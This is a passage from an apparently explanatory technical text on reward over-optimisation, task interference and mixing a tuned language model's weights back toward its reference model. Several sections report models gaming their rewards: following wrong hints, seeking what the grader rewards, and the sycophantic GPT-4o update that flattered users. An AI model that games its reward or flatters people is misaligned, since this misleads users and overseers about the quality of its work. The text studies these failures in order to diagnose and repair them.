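These results complicate Lambert's intuition, because the task that pushes hardest on the weights may not be the one whose score rises most. Both tasks matter for over-specialisation, since developers see the fast-rising score while the hard-pushing task could be causing most of the damage elsewhere. Wu and colleagues measured only the tasks they trained on, so their experiment shows an imbalance but not how much it harms other abilities.

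### Traits that no reward covers

What happens to a trait that the reward ignores depends on which answers it tends to appear in. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that this follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, such as its length or how much it flatters the user. Let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

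change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the answers that became more likely tend to have more of the trait. For instance, if half of a model's answers are long, and a step multiplies the probability of long answers by 1.1 and of short ones by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05 and the share of long answers rises from 50% to 55%. The reward need not mention length at all. The equation is exact for any trait that can be read off the prompt and answer, since it is really just bookkeeping. Its use is in showing where to look.

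Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model with half a billion weights. The model had to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a single letter, and each prompt included a suggestion from another person. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. They then tested the models on 512 questions where every suggestion was wrong. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

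In this example, training reinforced copying the hint even though the reward was accurate. A small model that can't reliably work out (36 + 22) × 6 without writing out the steps does better by copying a hint that is right half the time than by guessing among four options. The damage appears only when the hint is wrong.

More varied training may not cure this, because it could favour a more general trick over one that works in only one task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader will reward. If a run divides its updates evenly among 100 environments, for example,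 1% of the updates reinforce a trick that works in one environment, while all the updates can reinforce guessing what the grader will reward. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety likewise makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

The evidence from real models is mixed so far. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported signs that reward-seeking grew over a reinforcement-learning run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3, before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect.

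### The added reward in GPT-4o

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how adding a reward can upset a working balance among existing ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company usually trains with rewards from several sources, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. Developers test many small changes to the training separately and then combine them into one model.

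The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, including the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

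In terms of the equations above, the primary reward added a term that opposed flattery, and the new reward added one that favoured it. The primary reward's influence shrank without anyone having to reduce its coefficient.

OpenAI's review missed the problem for a related reason. Its pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy, and its trial with a small group of users relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up data as the new reward, which made the trial a poor way to find faults in that reward. Some expert testers sensed that something was off, but they had no figures to weigh against the positive results. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called that decision wrong.

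The episode suggests this mechanism but does not establish it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published neither the coefficients nor a comparison with a model trained without the new reward. Lambert's summary, that the added signal "overpowered" the primary rewards, is stronger than OpenAI's wording. To fix the problem, OpenAI first changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) and then went back to an earlier version of the model, which removed any improvements from the update along with the flattery.

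### When tasks conflict

The problems described so far come from rewards that are strong or incomplete. Tasks could also interfere with each other, because the weights that suit one are bad for another. How much they interfere seems to depend on the type of training.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on maths, science, logic puzzles and programming. Their reference model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's answers, so it was not a raw base model. They either mixed the data from all four tasks or trained on one task after another. Accuracy, in per cent:

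| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| SFT, mixed tasks | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT, one task after another | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed tasks | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, one task after another | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

SFT on one task after another left the model worse than the reference on everything. Zhu and colleagues report an average decline of 23.1%, but that figure averages relative changes and comes mostly from the collapse on logic puzzles. The average loss is about 8 percentage points, similar in size to the average gain from reinforcement learning in stages. Mixing the data removed the problem for SFT, so the conflict arises mainly because later training overwrites earlier training.

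Training on a single task produced the same pattern. SFT on science raised the science score by 8.6 points but cut the logic score from 31% to 10%. Across all the untrained tasks, SFT lowered scores by an average of 5.1 points, while reinforcement learning raised them by 2.3.

SFT also changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning did. The average length of the weight difference was 7.4 for SFT and about 0.03 for reinforcement learning. SFT moved 93% of the weights by more than a tiny threshold, compared with about 20% for reinforcement learning. The changes that reinforcement learning made for different tasks were almost at right angles, so they barely affect each other, whereas the SFT changes overlapped heavily and sometimes pointed in opposite directions.

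Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. First, SFT trains the model to imitate answers that someone else wrote, which may be very different from anything it would write itself. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so it has to change less. Second, the advantages within a GRPO group add up to zero, so any direction of change that all the answers share cancels out, and only the differences between good and bad answers remain. SFT has no such cancellation, so whatever the example answers have in common contributes fully to the weight update.

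The researchers tested one small model and trained only a compact set of added weights. All four tasks also reward much the same behaviour, careful reasoning followed by a correct answer. Less similar tasks can conflict badly in reinforcement learning. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two base models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, either on maths or on following checkable constraints. As the constraint training went on, the models became less likely to solve problems from AIME, a hard maths competition, whether they had 4 attempts or 32.

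The models did not seem to have lost their mathematical ability. The constraint training had taught them to begin with an answer instead of working step by step. The models before and after training differed most at the first token, where the difference was at least ten times that in the middle of the answer in nearly every case. When Wei and colleagues controlled how an answer opened, its chance of success changed accordingly. The training therefore probably changed mostly which approach the models chose. This is a hopeful sign for repair, since an ability that is still in the weights should be easier to recover than one that training has erased.

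Recovering the lost performance with more training was difficult. When one model moved from training on constraints to training on maths, the share of prompts with both right and wrong answers fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps. Groups in which every answer gets the same reward give GRPO no training signal, so learning had nearly stalled even though the model still failed every attempt at about half the problems.

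### How real quality rises and then falls

Calling any of this over-optimisation requires a claim about real quality, which is expensive to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoids this problem by using a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges and treating its score, the gold reward, as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, as proxies. They then trained a language model using only a proxy's score, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold reward model.

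The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, then levelled off and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, which here was a GPT-3 model after SFT, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

R = d(a − b log d)

The score is measured from the reference model, so R is zero at the start. The constant a sets how fast quality improves early on, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation eats into the gain. To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

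dR/dd = a − b log d − b = 0

so log d = a/b − 1, and the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The second derivative is −b/d, which is negative, so this is a maximum. Substituting back gives the height of the peak as b × d.

If a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.79 when d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. If training continues to twice that d, the KL divergence reaches 80 and the gold score drops to 1.10, although the proxy score is higher than ever. At d = 12.2 the whole gain is gone. At half the peak's d, with only a quarter of its KL divergence, the model already has 85% of the maximum gain, so stopping somewhat early loses much less than stopping late.

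The position of the peak depends strongly on the quality of the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b and about the same a. In the example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106. But a larger language model did not over-optimise sooner, as models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which training pushes answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better up to a page and worse after that.

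The multi-task cases fit this pattern if the combined reward is a proxy for the overall quality of the answers. A constraint checker counts words correctly, but it is a poor measure of quality because it ignores everything else about the answer. This matters little until training has pushed the model to answers whose only merit is the right number of words. The exact curve may not carry over, though, because Gao and colleagues fitted it to learned reward models, and the errors of a programmed checker may follow a different pattern.

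### Whether a penalty can prevent the fall

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, adding a KL penalty, the obvious safeguard, did not raise the gold score the model could reach at any given distance from the reference model. It only made training settle closer to the reference model, much as stopping early would. The penalised runs also had higher proxy scores at the same distance, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

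Later experiments with program-checked rewards mostly gave the same result. The Tülu 3 team varied the strength of the penalty in RLVR and found that weaker penalties let the model move further from its starting point, which typically went with lower average scores across their tests. Wei and colleagues took a model that had trained on maths and then trained it to follow constraints, using four penalty strengths from 0 to 0.12. Weak penalties only delayed the loss in maths performance. The strongest mostly prevented it but gave the smallest gain in following constraints. No setting preserved maths performance while matching the gain of the run without a penalty. Yoon and colleagues tried a stronger penalty on their constraint-trained model and found the same drawback.

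How far it is safe to go also depends on how much evidence the proxy rests on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, revised the scaling laws to include this. With M human comparisons to train the reward model and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. Raising K beyond about log M brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation, so the limit should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6. If the gain followed the formula exactly, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by about 40%.

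Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward as M changed. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence that it follows a square root. They optimised against the proxies only by choosing among or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written, which is gentler than training a language model against them. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than picking the best of n answers to reach the same point. A safe limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to the safe limit for another, presumably including mixing weights.

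### Over-optimisation, forgetting or interference

The three explanations for an over-specialised model lead to different predictions about its answers to the target benchmark's own prompts and about the effect of moving its weights part of the way back to the base model's.

| Explanation | Real quality on the target's prompts | Effect of moving part of the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Falls while the score rises | The score falls and real quality recovers |
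| Forgetting | Rises with the score | Lost abilities recover, probably at some cost to the real gain |
| Task interference | Rises for the dominant task, while another trained task stalls or declines | The dominant task loses ground, and the other recovers at most part of what it should have gained |

If two trained tasks need different weights, the reference model is not especially good at either. Moving back towards it can undo harm to the weaker task, but the reference model lacks the improvement that training on that task should have produced. Rebalancing the tasks or training them separately would make more sense.

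The constraint-trained models fit over-optimisation best, because their answers to the benchmark's own prompts got worse. Interference between trained tasks is unlikely, since these models were rewarded only for satisfying constraints. GPT-4o also looks over-optimised, because users had approved the flattering answers. The fall in the logic score from 31% to 9% under SFT seems instead to come from forgetting or interference. Nothing suggests that the examples were a bad measure of logic, and the model did fine when it trained on all the tasks together.

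Forgetting is harder to rule out than the table suggests. A model that has forgotten how to write helpful answers will write unhelpful ones to every prompt, including those of the target benchmark, so a fall in quality there is not conclusive evidence of over-optimisation. A recovery after mixing the model back towards its base is not conclusive either. The image classifier in the first section improved slightly on its target when its developers mixed it halfway back, even though its labels had been correct all along. It is stronger evidence if mixing back lowers the target score while independent judges' ratings of the same answers rise.

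Another test, which needs no mixing, is to sample several answers to each prompt from the reference model before any training and check whether the worse answers tend to get higher rewards. If they do, the Price equation implies that training will start by making them more common, which is over-optimisation. If reward and quality are unrelated in these samples, a later decline is more likely to be forgetting. In a similar test, the Beam developers predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning and the constant they had already fitted. Sampling can miss faults that the reference model almost never shows, such as the one-word answer "config", because these may not appear in any sample.

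## How mixing the weights with the reference model works

Whatever damaged the tuned model, the repair takes the same few steps:

1. Check that the tuned and reference models share an architecture, a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and an ancestry.
2. Subtract the reference model's weights from the tuned model's to get the weight difference.
3. Build a model at each of several values of λ, for instance 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.
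4. Run these models, and the two original ones, through the same tests.
5. Keep the best of them, which may turn out to be the tuned model.

The architectures have to match because the arithmetic pairs up the weights one by one. The tokenizers have to match because a language model stores a separate list of weights for each token in its vocabulary. If token 5,000 is "river" in one model and a closing bracket in the other, the average represents neither token. Developers sometimes add tokens during post-training, for example to mark where a user's turn begins, and the reference model has no weights to pair with the ones for those tokens.

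It is harder to tell whether two models share a pretraining run, since models of identical shape can come from separate runs. The norm of the difference between their weights gives a quick check. For unrelated models with similar weight norms, it is about 1.4 times the norm of either model's weights, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the weights by a small fraction of their norm.

Building a mix requires no training, only one pass through the two files of weights, so most of the work is in testing, with one evaluation per λ. Running the mix takes no more compute than running a single model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, contrast this with combining the predictions of separate models, which takes about twice as much compute for two models.

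*L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a very small language model, includes a complete sweep. The developers mixed the model after SFT with the raw base model it started from, and averaged the scores on six tests:

| λ | Average score, % |
|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 41.41 |
| 0.25 | 41.38 |
| 0.5 | 41.47 |
| 0.75 | 41.33 |
| 0.875 | 41.50 |
| 1 (tuned) | 41.37 |

The developers released the model with λ = 0.875. The scores in the sweep differ by less than 0.2 points, and the worst comes right before the best, which looks like noise. The developers say the difference is too small to establish a general benefit. They also didn't consider chat quality when choosing λ, although SFT is normally meant to improve it. A sweep takes little enough compute to run routinely, but it can only find a good compromise if the tests cover both what training improved and what it damaged.

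### Why the average of two networks can work

It is a little surprising that averaging weights works at all, since two networks that compute the same function can average to one that always outputs zero. For example, a network might have two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input x by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. With weights 1 and −1, it computes the absolute value of x. With weights −1 and 1 it does the same, because the units have only swapped weights. Averaging these two networks gives weights 0 and 0, so the output is zero for every x.

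A layer with n hidden units has n! such orderings, or more than 3.6 million for ten units. Two networks trained separately will almost certainly end up with different ones. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) reviews methods that reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. A tuned model and its reference model rarely need reordering, because pretraining has already set each unit's function and fine-tuning mostly adjusts how the unit performs it.

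Researchers measure whether averaging works by the loss barrier, the largest rise in error along the straight line between the two models. Write L(λ) for the loss of the mixed model, where lower is better. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) defines the barrier as

barrier = max over λ of [ L(λ) − (1 − λ) L(0) − λ L(1) ]

The last two terms give a straight-line interpolation between the two models' losses. If the barrier is about zero, the two models are linearly connected.

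Other definitions subtract the plain average of the two losses or the higher of them. The choice matters for a tuned model and its reference because their losses usually differ. Suppose the reference model has a loss of 3.0 on the target task and the tuned model has a loss of 2.0. If the loss falls steadily between them, there is no bump, but subtracting the average of 2.5 gives a barrier of 0.5 because the reference model is worse. If instead the halfway model has a loss of 2.9, the mix is much worse than the expected 2.5, but subtracting the higher loss gives no barrier because 2.9 is still below 3.0.

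Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how much two networks need to have in common for mixes of their weights to work. They made two copies of an image classifier, trained them on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error at 30 points along the line between the two sets of final weights. When the copies shared only their random starting weights, the error of the mixes rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. When the copies also shared the first part of their training, this rise in error disappeared. The shared part had to be 3% of the training for a small network and 20% for a larger one on ImageNet. The result was the same when the copies had a full-length run after the split, so the shorter separate training did not explain it.

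Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a very long first part of their training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found no barrier between two such image models. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) mixed DistilGPT-2, a small language model, with a model of identical architecture trained from scratch on other text, and every mix failed at basic language tasks. Shared pretraining doesn't guarantee that a mix will work, though. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuning one pretrained language model several times can lead to a few separate low-loss regions, which correspond to different ways of solving the task.

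Most of these experiments compare two descendants of one model, whereas mixing back compares a model with its own ancestor. Distance matters in both cases. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for the halfway mix,

L(0.5) − ½ [L(0) + L(1)] ≤ (K / 8) × (length of the weight difference)²

where K is the greatest curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply its slope can change. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the bound. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, SFT moved the weights about 250 times as far as reinforcement learning did, so with the same K the bound is about 60,000 times as large for the SFT models. That doesn't mean they have a barrier, only that this argument can't rule one out. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) suggests large distances as a possible reason why mixing with the base made two of its three models worse.

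A barrier of zero also guarantees little, because anyone can get the straight-line result without changing the weights, by sending each request to the tuned model with probability λ and to the reference model otherwise. Mixing is worthwhile only if it does better than this. In the image experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, mixing did at least as well as the straight line at every λ, on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets.

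Part of the reason may be that the more confident model tends to determine the mix's answer. Wortsman and colleagues looked at the simplest case, in which fine-tuning changes only the last layer. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the scores that the two models give each possible label. If the reference model scores a sketch of a dog 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and the tuned model scores it 2 and 3, the averages are 3.5 and 2, so the mix correctly chooses "dog". The tuned model was usually more confident on photographs like those it had trained on, and the reference model on most of the shifted sets, so each tended to determine the answer where it was better.

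When fine-tuning changes every layer, the equivalence is only approximate, and the approximation gets worse as the weights move further from the reference model's. An over-optimised language model's confidence also may not match the quality of its output. For example, a model rewarded for flattery during training may be most confident when it flatters.

### A quadratic model of gain and damage

A simple calculation shows when mixing can beat the straight-line trade. Suppose that along the line between the models, the loss on the target task is a parabola with its lowest point at the tuned model. The loss on held-out tests is another parabola, with its lowest point at the reference model. The target loss above its minimum is then proportional to (1 − λ)², and the held-out loss above its minimum to λ². As shares of what the tuned model gained and lost,

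gain kept = 1 − (1 − λ)² = 2λ − λ²

damage kept = λ²

| λ | Gain kept | Damage kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 56% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 81% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The model halfway between the two (λ = 0.5) keeps three quarters of the gain and a quarter of the damage. The trade-off is best for the first small step back from the tuned model. Going from λ = 1 to 0.9 loses 1% of the gain and removes 19% of the damage, because the target loss is nearly flat around the tuned model, while the held-out loss is steepest there.

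The result assumes that the line has no barrier and that both losses are parabolas along it. It also applies to losses, which change smoothly, while a benchmark score can jump when an answer goes from nearly right to right. Each model must also be at the best point on the line for its own tests. A tuned model is not at that point for the target task if its training stopped while it was still improving fast, and a reference model may not be there for the held-out tests if it was still learning general skills.

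To relax the assumption about the tuned model, let the target task have its best point at λ = m, which can lie on either side of the tuned model. For m above 0.5,

gain kept = (2mλ − λ²) / (2m − 1)

If training stopped early and m = 3, the halfway model keeps only 55% of the gain, so mixing is less attractive.

Over-optimisation puts m below 1 because real quality peaks before λ reaches 1, while the proxy is still rising. If m = 0.7, the model at λ = 0.7 has 122.5% of the tuned model's real gain on the target task and 49% of its damage. At λ = 0.4, the real gain equals the tuned model's and the damage falls to 16%. Every λ between 0.4 and 1 therefore gives more real gain and less damage than the tuned model. Lowering λ sacrifices real gain to reduce damage only below 0.7.

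If the target benchmark score still follows 2λ − λ², it loses 9% of its gain as λ drops from 1 to 0.7, even though the real quality rises. A team that chose λ by that score would keep the over-optimised model.

If gain and damage are both proportional to λ, the halfway model keeps half of each, and λ = 0.8 keeps 80% of each. Mixing then does no better than sending each request to one of the two models at random. This could happen if the new behaviour is itself the damage. For instance, if a model has learned to write longer answers and the held-out test rewards brevity, each reduction in λ may shorten the answers and restore the brevity score at a constant rate. Mixing can also do worse than random choice. If the target loss rises between the two models, the halfway mix may keep 25% of the gain and 75% of the damage.

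The half-and-half image classifier in the first section, which was trained on correct labels, kept 106% of the gain on ImageNet. With these parabolas, the best point would then be at about λ = 0.72.

### Overadaptation

Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the same effect in language models and attributed it to noise in the training data. They call it overadaptation, meaning that the tuned model fits its fine-tuning data so closely that mixing in the reference model improves it even on the task it was tuned for.

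The reference models were the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The SFT data was Dolly, a dataset of instructions and answers for writing, summarising, classification and similar tasks. The target benchmark was MT-Bench, which has 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. Llama's score soon fell with more training passes over Dolly.

The main comparison used models trained for one pass through the data, with or without a penalty added to the training loss. One kind of penalty kept the weights small, and the other kept them close to the reference model's. The weights of the penalised models were then averaged with those of their reference models.

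| Training | Averaged with reference | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | no | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on size of weights | no | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Penalty on distance from reference | no | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Penalty on size of weights | yes | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty on distance from reference | yes | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

For Llama, the better penalty raised the score from 5.68 to 5.84, and averaging raised it further to 5.96. Averaging helped in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.29 points.

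Some of these differences are close to the noise. When Hao and colleagues repeated the averaged Llama run with five random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.06 and ranged from 5.84, which equals the score without averaging, to 6.01. The gains on Qwen and Gemma are mostly larger, and six improvements out of six would be unlikely if averaging did nothing. But repeating the run with different seeds doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a different set of 80 questions.

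The choice of λ may also have helped the averaged models a little. Hao and colleagues tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, and chose among them using the loss on 600 examples that GPT-4 had written to resemble MT-Bench. The averaged models therefore had one more setting tuned on data similar to the test. The table has no row for plain SFT with averaging, so it shows what averaging adds to a penalty but not what it does alone.

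On held-out tests of general knowledge (MMLU) and common sense (Commonsense-QA), the averaged Llama models had better trade-offs than the tuned ones, especially with λ above 0.5. Hao and colleagues also tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Averaging improved the LoRA model almost entirely on the target, raising its MT-Bench score from 5.83 to 5.99. Its Commonsense-QA score rose only from 73.71 to 73.87, and its MMLU score barely changed.

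### The bias and variance argument

To explain the gain on the target, Hao and colleagues use linear regression, in which a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Pretraining is Task 1 and fine-tuning is Task 2. The true weights for the two tasks share a large part, and each task adds a smaller random part of its own. The models have more weights than training examples, so they can fit every example perfectly, including random errors in the labels.

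The tuned model is the one closest to the reference model that fits all the Task 2 examples. For this model, the approximate error that Hao and colleagues derive for a mix on new Task 2 examples simplifies to

error(λ) = U + B(1 − λ)² + Vλ²

U is error from whatever the examples can't reveal, and mixing doesn't affect it. B measures what the reference model doesn't know about Task 2 but the examples can teach. This is the bias, and it disappears as λ approaches 1. V measures the harm from fitting random errors in the labels. This is the variance, and it grows with λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best mix:

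λ = B / (B + V)

If the labels contain any noise, V is positive and the best λ is below 1. Suppose B = 7 and V = 3. Apart from U, the error is 7 for the reference model, 3 for the tuned model, and 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.1 at the best mix, λ = 0.7. Reducing λ slightly from 1 adds very little bias, because B is multiplied by the square of that small reduction, while the error from noise falls roughly in proportion to the reduction.

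The approximate error on Task 1 grows as λ², like the damage in the quadratic model. The theory assumes the reference model is already very good at Task 1, so anything fine-tuning adds mostly harms its performance on that task.

The penalty reduces the same noise as mixing does. In the theory, mixing improves Task 2 further only if the penalty is weaker than ideal. At the ideal strength, the formula for the best λ gives 1, and mixing a penalised model back can then only help with Task 1. Hao and colleagues argue that the ideal strength is hard to find in practice, and their simulation of the gain on Task 2 uses a penalty 1,000 times weaker than the best one they had found. In the language-model experiments they tried only four penalty strengths, so a weaker-than-ideal penalty could explain why mixing helped, but this isn't proven.

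Extending the theorem from linear regression to a language model is a large step. It is reasonable if fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the outputs respond almost linearly to the change. The theorem also assumes particular conditions on the data, such as fine-tuning inputs that vary in far fewer ways than pretraining inputs. It makes the experimental result plausible, but doesn't let us predict the right λ for a real model.

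### When the reward is wrong

The theory also assumes that the labels are right on average, with noise equally likely to point in any direction. This limitation matters more for over-optimised models, because a faulty reward is wrong in a consistent direction. A reward model that favours long answers, for example, favours them on nearly every prompt.

In the simplest extension of the linear model, training moves the weights by a useful change d plus a harmful change s that comes from the faulty reward. The mix is then off target by (1 − λ)d in the useful direction and by λs in the harmful one. If the two directions are at right angles and errors in both matter equally,

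error(λ) = (1 − λ)² |d|² + λ² |s|²

where |d| and |s| are the lengths of the changes. This has the same shape as before, with |s|² in place of V, so mixing back can still help. The resemblance also means that a peak at λ = 0.7 can't reveal whether the cause was noisy data or a wrong reward.

The two causes need different remedies. Better labels, or several labels per example, reduce noise, but they don't change s if they come from the same faulty judge. That judge also can't find the best λ, because it scores s as an improvement. Hao and colleagues could choose λ on separately written examples, but a team with a faulty reward needs another measure of quality, and if it had a good one, it might have trained on that instead.

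Mixing also leaves a share λ of the harmful change in place. Removing the rest may be enough when training has pushed the model too far in a useful direction. If the best answers are 400 words long and training has moved the model from 200 to 600, a λ near 0.5 might bring it close to 400. The effect is less clear when training has introduced a new kind of fault, such as the one-word answer "config" in the second section. Keeping half of the weight change could leave that trick as common as before or remove it entirely, and a theory that assumes everything changes smoothly is little help in predicting which.

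### Why mixing differs from stopping earlier

Mixing undoes part of the training, but the result generally differs from an earlier checkpoint. The mixes lie on the straight line between the reference weights and the fine-tuned weights, while training generally follows a curved path between them.

The simplest case is a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and shallow in others. In a direction with curvature h, plain gradient descent with small steps covers a share 1 − exp(−ht) of the distance to the minimum by time t. With curvatures of 10 and 1, training has covered only 21% of the distance in the shallow direction when it has covered 90% in the steep one. Stopping there keeps most of what the model learns fast and little of what it learns slowly, whereas a mix with λ = 0.5 keeps half of both.

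Whether mixing works better than using an earlier checkpoint depends on when the damage happened. If the model learned its task first and began to exploit the reward only near the end, an earlier checkpoint could be free of the fault, while a mix would retain some of it. If the useful and harmful changes happened at the same time, or the useful ones happened slowly, no early checkpoint has the full skill, so mixing has an advantage.

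(Hao and colleagues' theory doesn't settle this. It represents early stopping by a penalty on the distance from the reference model, which also favours the steep directions but is not quite the same thing.)

Experiments that compare mixing with early stopping mostly favour mixing. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, on maths problems for ten epochs of SFT. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell, so stopping early would have kept variety but sacrificed accuracy.

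They avoided the choice by averaging the weights of the last checkpoint with those of the checkpoint after the first pass, so their reference was an early SFT checkpoint rather than the raw base model. Over a range of λ, the mix had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and did better with many attempts than the early one, and no single checkpoint from the run did both.

Dang and colleagues explain the result with a bound. If e is a model's average failure rate per attempt and v is the variance of its success rate across problems, then

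average pass@k ≤ 1 − (e² + v)^(k/2)

A model that always solves some problems and never solves others has a large v. The quantities e and v are also a bias and a variance, but v describes differences between problems, whereas V above came from noisy labels. Longer training lowered e and raised v, and stopping early did the reverse. Mixing lowered both. A higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, also increased variety but produced more wrong answers.

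Reinforcement learning also worked best, and needed less data, when it started from the mix. Starting from the last SFT checkpoint improved pass@1 slowly, and starting from an early checkpoint with good variety worked better. The main experiments used models with at most 2 billion weights, and Dang and colleagues leave open whether problems appear in larger models.

Wortsman and colleagues made a similar comparison for image classifiers. They varied the number of passes, the learning rate and a penalty on distance from the reference model, among other settings. None of these matched the best combinations of target and shifted accuracy that they got by changing λ. The only other method that matched them was a running average of the weights during training, which is also a form of mixing.

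Lin and colleagues compared ways to reduce forgetting in a language model with 3 billion weights. The reference model was the checkpoint from before RLHF. They tried early stopping, penalties on the weights, LoRA, and distillation, which here means training the model to keep its outputs close to the reference model's. All of these reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Averaging had a better trade-off between the two than nearly all the other methods. But the reward came from a reward model, so it is also a proxy, and losing some of it may have been beneficial.

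Early stopping saves training time, but only a team that kept its intermediate checkpoints can go back to one afterwards. Mixing needs only the reference weights and the final fine-tuned weights, so anyone can try it on a released model whose reference checkpoint is public.

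## What mixing back has recovered in experiments

Researchers have used mixing to recover general knowledge, long-context ability, varied answers and calibration. In most of their experiments, later training had not maintained an ability that an earlier checkpoint still had. Recovering from a faulty reward is a different problem. Only one experiment below measured such a recovery with a separate judge of quality, and mixing was less successful in that experiment.

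### General abilities after RLHF

Lin and colleagues started from OpenLLaMA-3B after SFT on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, so the reference model could already chat. Most of their tests used a simple form of RLHF. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model then trained to imitate those answers. Translation and reading comprehension declined throughout, while the score on common-sense questions rose at first and fell later, so an early check of that ability would have been misleading.

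Mixing recovered part of these losses while reducing reward less than nearly all the remedies listed in the previous section. Lin and colleagues also compared it with two other remedies.

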